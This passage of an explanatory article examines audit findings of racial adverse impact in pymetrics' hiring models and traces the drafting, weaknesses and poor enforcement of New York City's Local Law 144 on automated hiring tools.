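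Most of the failures were by a wide margin. In the 82 positions, matching the recommendation rate of the most selected group would have meant 11,513 more recommendations among 39,986 applications, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises the standard of evidence so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. Without the correction, the number of flagged positions rises from 82 to 136 for Black applicants (17.6%) and from 47 to 75 for Asian applicants (8.5%). The researchers suggest that regulators may also care about the uncorrected figures, because an investigation usually concerns one employer.

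Missing data are a bigger problem. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study. Some employers did not let pymetrics collect this information, which may partly explain why the response rate was far below the company's figure of 75%. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the positions and people affected, which is probably right for the totals. But the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race play the games differently from those who don't.

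Some of the flagged positions may also fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London. Even for positions that US law covers, the researchers could not tell whether an employer could justify a gap as related to the job, because they had no measure of applicants' ability or of the models' validity. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model at a similar cost, or how hiring managers used the recommendations.

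Pymetrics did much better on gender, with adverse impact against women in only 17 positions and against men in one. Results were worse for groups defined by both race and gender, which the Northeastern audit had excluded. Almost 44% of Black women's applications, and 35% of Black men's, went to positions with adverse impact against their group. These figures are higher than the one for all Black applicants, which may be partly because each group's rate is compared with the highest rate among more groups. But testing race and gender separately would miss some of these positions.

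### Why a model can pass the test and fail applicants

A model that passed on the bias group can fail in use just because the mix of applicants is different. Suppose a model rewards quick reactions and passes 60% of younger players and 40% of older ones, whatever their race. In the bias group, half the Black players and half the white players are young, so both groups pass at 50% and the ratio is 1. Now suppose that 80% of the white applicants for a job are young, but only 20% of the Black applicants are. Then 56% of the white applicants and 44% of the Black applicants pass, and the ratio falls to 0.79.

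Pymetrics used the bias group both to search for a fair model and to test the chosen one, which could also make the test too optimistic. With about 2,000 players in each racial group, chance can move the ratio by several hundredths, and such a search tends to pick models whose ratios chance has raised. A model that scored 0.82 on the bias group might have a true ratio below 0.8. Testing the chosen model on players not used in the search would have reduced this problem.

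Neither explanation accounts for the company's later checks. Pymetrics said that it withdrew and replaced any model that failed these checks on real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues do not report how long each flagged model stayed in use or whether the company replaced it, so the checks may eventually have worked for some of the 82 positions. Others may have involved customised models or models built before the audit. The Northeastern team's verdict covered only the standard process as it stood in 2020.

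### Repeated rejection by the same vendor

Testing each model separately also cannot show whether the same people are rejected for every position they apply for. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected people at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. In a few cases, the repeated rejections occurred because 42 models served more than one company. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same stored game results.

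Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each company decided independently. They take the difference as a sign that reliance on one vendor causes the repeated rejections. But the experimenters designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so independent recruiters might also repeatedly reject the same weak candidates.

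The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on 939 past applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had sought, an applicant had to apply for 25 of them to bring the risk of being rejected for all 25 below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

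Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment, and Polli does not appear to have replied publicly. She helped the researchers obtain and understand the data, and they thank her for it. Their agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not change or veto the findings. Bana had expected the company's models to exemplify best practice, partly because of its published audits. She and her co-authors worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and they want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

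## Local Law 144: Polli's support, the critics and the results

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who screen applicants with certain kinds of software to commission a bias audit every year and post a summary of the results. It does not require disclosure from the companies that sell the software, though the original bill, Int. 1894, put the main duty on them.

### From a rule for sellers to a rule for employers

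Laurie Cumbo, the city council's majority leader, sponsored the bill. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020) describes the bill's original text and names pymetrics as a product the bill would cover. That version would have banned the sale of hiring tools in the city unless they had undergone a bias audit in the past year, and it would have required sellers to offer buyers a new audit each year at no extra cost.

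The council held a hearing on the bill in November 2020. The amended text, *Int. No. 1894-A*, is dated 1 November 2021, and the council passed it nine days later by 38 votes to 4. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became law that December.

| | 2020 bill | 2021 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the audit | Companies selling tools in the city | Employers and employment agencies using them |
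| Groups covered | All those protected by the city's code, including by age, disability and sexual orientation | Sex, race and ethnicity |
| Who sees the results | The buyer | The public, in a summary on the employer's website |
| When applicants hear of the tool | Within 30 days of its use | At least 10 business days before its use |

Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said shortly after the vote that the council had watered the bill down. The council had dropped most of the protected groups and released sellers from any direct duty. But the amendments gave the public a right to see results that the first version would have sent only to buyers, and they required notice to applicants early enough for applicants to act on it.

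### What Polli and pymetrics did for the bill

Polli endorsed the bill when it still applied to companies that sell hiring tools. In SHRM's *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools*, published in December 2020, she said there was no reason to leave out clear information about bias. She repeated her argument that software is easier to correct than people, and said that with the bill's audits "we can ensure that algorithms are held to these higher standards". *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools* (O'Brien, 2021) reported that her company lobbied for the legislation. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, she said the measure "could be a big moment" for responsible regulation of hiring software.

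Other vendors also supported the proposed law. Athena Karp, chief executive of HiredScore, told the council's hearing that candidates should know how employers use such technology, according to CBS News' *New York City wants to restrict artificial intelligence in hiring*. HireVue, which sells video interviews, welcomed a law that would hold every vendor to the standards HireVue said it already met.

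O'Brien wrote that the legislation favoured firms like pymetrics that already published fairness audits. This is plausible, because an employer who needs an audit has a reason to buy from a vendor that can supply one. An audit also requires data on applicants' race and sex, which pymetrics had been asking players of its games to provide for years. One vendor told the city in 2022 that most vendors had no such data and that employers often refused to share it.

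A law like this is partly meant to reward companies that test their products, so a commercial motive doesn't make the policy wrong. The more serious complaint is that the requirements were too easy. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told O'Brien that vendors would only have to satisfy "some rudimentary set of requirements that are very easy to meet".

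How easy that would be depended largely on the rules that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to write. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) collects 20 online comments on the first draft. None came from Polli, pymetrics or its new owner, Harver. HireVue did comment, but was less enthusiastic than before. It objected to a "one size fits all" approach and asked the city to wait until six months after the final rules to begin enforcement.

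### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The law defines an AEDT as software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

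DCWP's rules define those words narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law therefore covers a bank that rejects everyone pymetrics does not recommend, but a bank that gives the pymetrics result and the résumé equal weight could argue that it isn't covered.

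The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) pointed out in its 2022 comment that an employer could use two automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), weight them equally, and escape the law for both. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, warned that employers would describe almost any use of a tool as part of a holistic judgement. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the definition narrowed further to tools that employers rely on exclusively. The law firm's and the Chamber's letters are both in the city's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023).

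The auditor of a covered tool calculates each group's selection rate, or a comparable rate if the tool gives scores, and then the impact ratios. The city's worked examples also included combined groups such as Black women, which the Northeastern audit of pymetrics had left out. Jiahao Chen, who runs an auditing business, welcomed this as a strengthening of federal standards. BABL AI audited pymetrics in 2023, the year the city began enforcing the law.

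Employers who use the same tool may pool their applicant data for an audit. DCWP proposed this option in its revised rules in December 2022 and kept it in the final rules. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool before.

Pooling data from several employers helps small ones, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful test, but it can hide a problem at a single firm. If a vendor's clients together screen 10,000 Black and 10,000 white applicants and pass 5,460 and 6,000 of them, respectively, the pooled impact ratio is 0.546 / 0.60, or 0.91. If one of those clients screens 200 applicants from each group and passes 60 Black and 120 white applicants, its own ratio is 0.50, but it can post the pooled ratio of 0.91.

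Parity, an auditing company, warned the city in 2022 that overall figures could also hide discrimination in one type of job. The 2026 study of pymetrics confirmed this.

The law also sets no minimum score that a tool must meet. O'Brien's report said that employers could not use a tool unless an audit showed it would not discriminate, but the law requires only that the tool be audited and that the employer post a summary. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.50 can publish that figure and keep using the tool. The employer would still risk a discrimination lawsuit under other laws, in which the published figure would help the plaintiff.

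Applicants who live in the city must receive notice of the tool and of the qualifications and characteristics it assesses. They may ask for an alternative process or an accommodation, but DCWP said in its draft rules that employers did not have to provide an alternative process. The NYCLU called the result "an empty protection". DLA Piper overstates the provision by calling it a right to opt out.

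Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and any others that day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so 30 days could cost at most $44,000, which is very little for a large bank. Failing to notify an applicant is also a separate violation. If the city counted each applicant, an employer who screened 1,000 New Yorkers in one day without notice could owe up to $500,000. Fines that large could deter employers, but only if DCWP found the violations.

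### What the critics wanted instead

A dozen groups, including the NYCLU and the AI Now Institute, told the council in November 2020 that the bill did not go far enough. Their letter, Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), asked for a duty to correct disparate impacts as well as measure them, a duty to consider less discriminatory alternatives, and a right for rejected applicants to sue. Albert Fox Cahn, the project's director, told the council that the bill as drafted would be "a rubber stamp for some of the worst forms of algorithmic discrimination". A later letter, Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, asked the council to replace the audits with a complete moratorium on the tools.

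Givens supported audits in principle but thought the city had chosen "a very weak and vague standard". She feared the audits would give vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products and objected that they left out age and disability.

The law left some groups out for a practical reason. The computer scientist Manish Raghavan had told the council, in *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), that an auditor cannot compare outcomes for groups on which the vendor has no data. Many applicants would rather not tell an employer about a disability or their sexual orientation, and he doubted that vendors should collect such information. The original bill's plan to test compliance with every anti-discrimination law was therefore impossible to carry out.

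This argument applies only to audits that compare selection rates. The NYCLU wanted auditors to examine what a tool measures, whether the job requires it, and which disabilities might lower a person's score. An auditor doesn't need to know how many applicants are autistic to ask whether a trading job requires recognising emotions in photographs. Age is also easier to record than disability, so lack of data is a weaker excuse for omitting age.

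Raghavan called the bill "a step in the right direction", but he wanted auditors to report differential validity, the gap in accuracy between groups that he and his colleagues had warned about in 2019. He thought having to publish the figure might push vendors to improve, even though differential validity is not in itself illegal. The final law does not require auditors to report it.

Stoyanovich's position changed less than her later criticism might suggest. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), she spoke in "strong support" of the bill and rejected the argument that the city could not afford to oversee hiring software during the pandemic. She said nobody would accept that excuse for unsafe food or medicine. But she also warned that much work remained to make the audits more than a rubber stamp, and she wanted them to show whether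 a tool picked good candidates any better than a coin flip.

By the time of *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* (2023), she had evidence that some hiring tools might be unreliable. She and her colleagues had tested two products that infer personality from job seekers' documents. Crystal often gave a different profile when the same résumé was submitted as a PDF instead of plain text, and Humantic AI gave different profiles for one person's résumé and LinkedIn page. A tool with such inconsistent results could still get excellent impact ratios.

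She therefore considered the notices at least as important as the audits. She proposed a short standard label, like the nutrition label on food, listing what a tool measures. Applicants could then challenge a criterion that had nothing to do with the job. She also complained that vendors, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the discussion of a law meant to protect job seekers.

Chen warned that auditors paid by the companies they examine would have a conflict of interest. DCWP had tightened its definition of an independent auditor after a commenter noticed that the first draft would have let a vendor's own staff do the audits, but the new definition still allowed companies to pay their auditors. Chen recommended that the city employ its own auditors to check the private ones, as financial regulators do.

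### Few employers posted an audit

After enforcement began, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%), according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

Supporters of the bill had compared it to the city's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. Diners can see when a restaurant has left the counts off its menu, but nobody can tell from an employer's website whether a missing audit breaks the law. The employer may not use automated hiring software, or may use it only as one factor among several and so fall outside DCWP's definition. The study therefore does not show how many of the other 373 employers were in breach.

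It does show that the law had made very little information public. Employers also had good reasons not to post results. They decide, at least initially, whether a tool is covered, and posting a poor ratio could invite a lawsuit. If the city wasn't checking, there was little risk in posting nothing. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

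A team led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) set out to "audit the audits" by analysing the documents that some employers had published under the law (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

### The state comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective".

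DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and the public posting. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but had made little use of either.

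The 17 are potential violations, and several may involve the same company, so they do not mean that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. But all 32 had at least tried to comply, since they came from lists, compiled from work by Cornell University and the ACLU, of companies that had published audits. The review did not measure how many employers used a covered tool and posted nothing, which would be the more serious breach.

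DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would miss many cases, because applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that software was involved, which makes complaints least likely where an employer has ignored the law completely.

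The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point carries little weight when most test complaints were misrouted. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violators without them, or investigate all the potential violations in the report.

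DLA Piper told employers that they might face more investigations and higher penalties. The department's promises support that forecast for companies that have posted a flawed audit, since their documents are easy to check, but the refusals are evidence against it for companies that have posted nothing.

Federal agencies are unlikely to make up the difference. The planned withdrawal of the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule would leave the city's requirements in force, because the city's own rules require impact ratios. But the withdrawal would make a federal investigation less likely when an employer posts a low ratio. Enforcement would then depend more on DCWP and on applicants who can afford to sue.

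### The law Polli had hoped for

Polli had wanted clear information about bias and a higher standard for algorithms. The law has led to a few dozen published audits in a city with thousands of employers, and it sets no standard for a tool to meet. Pymetrics' own policy was stricter, barring the company from deploying a model with an impact ratio below 0.8 on its test data.

The bill she praised in 2020 might have been easier to enforce. Raghavan and his colleagues surveyed the market in 2019 and found only 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments for screening applicants. A regulator could ask each vendor for an audit without first working out how much weight every employer in New York gave to a score.
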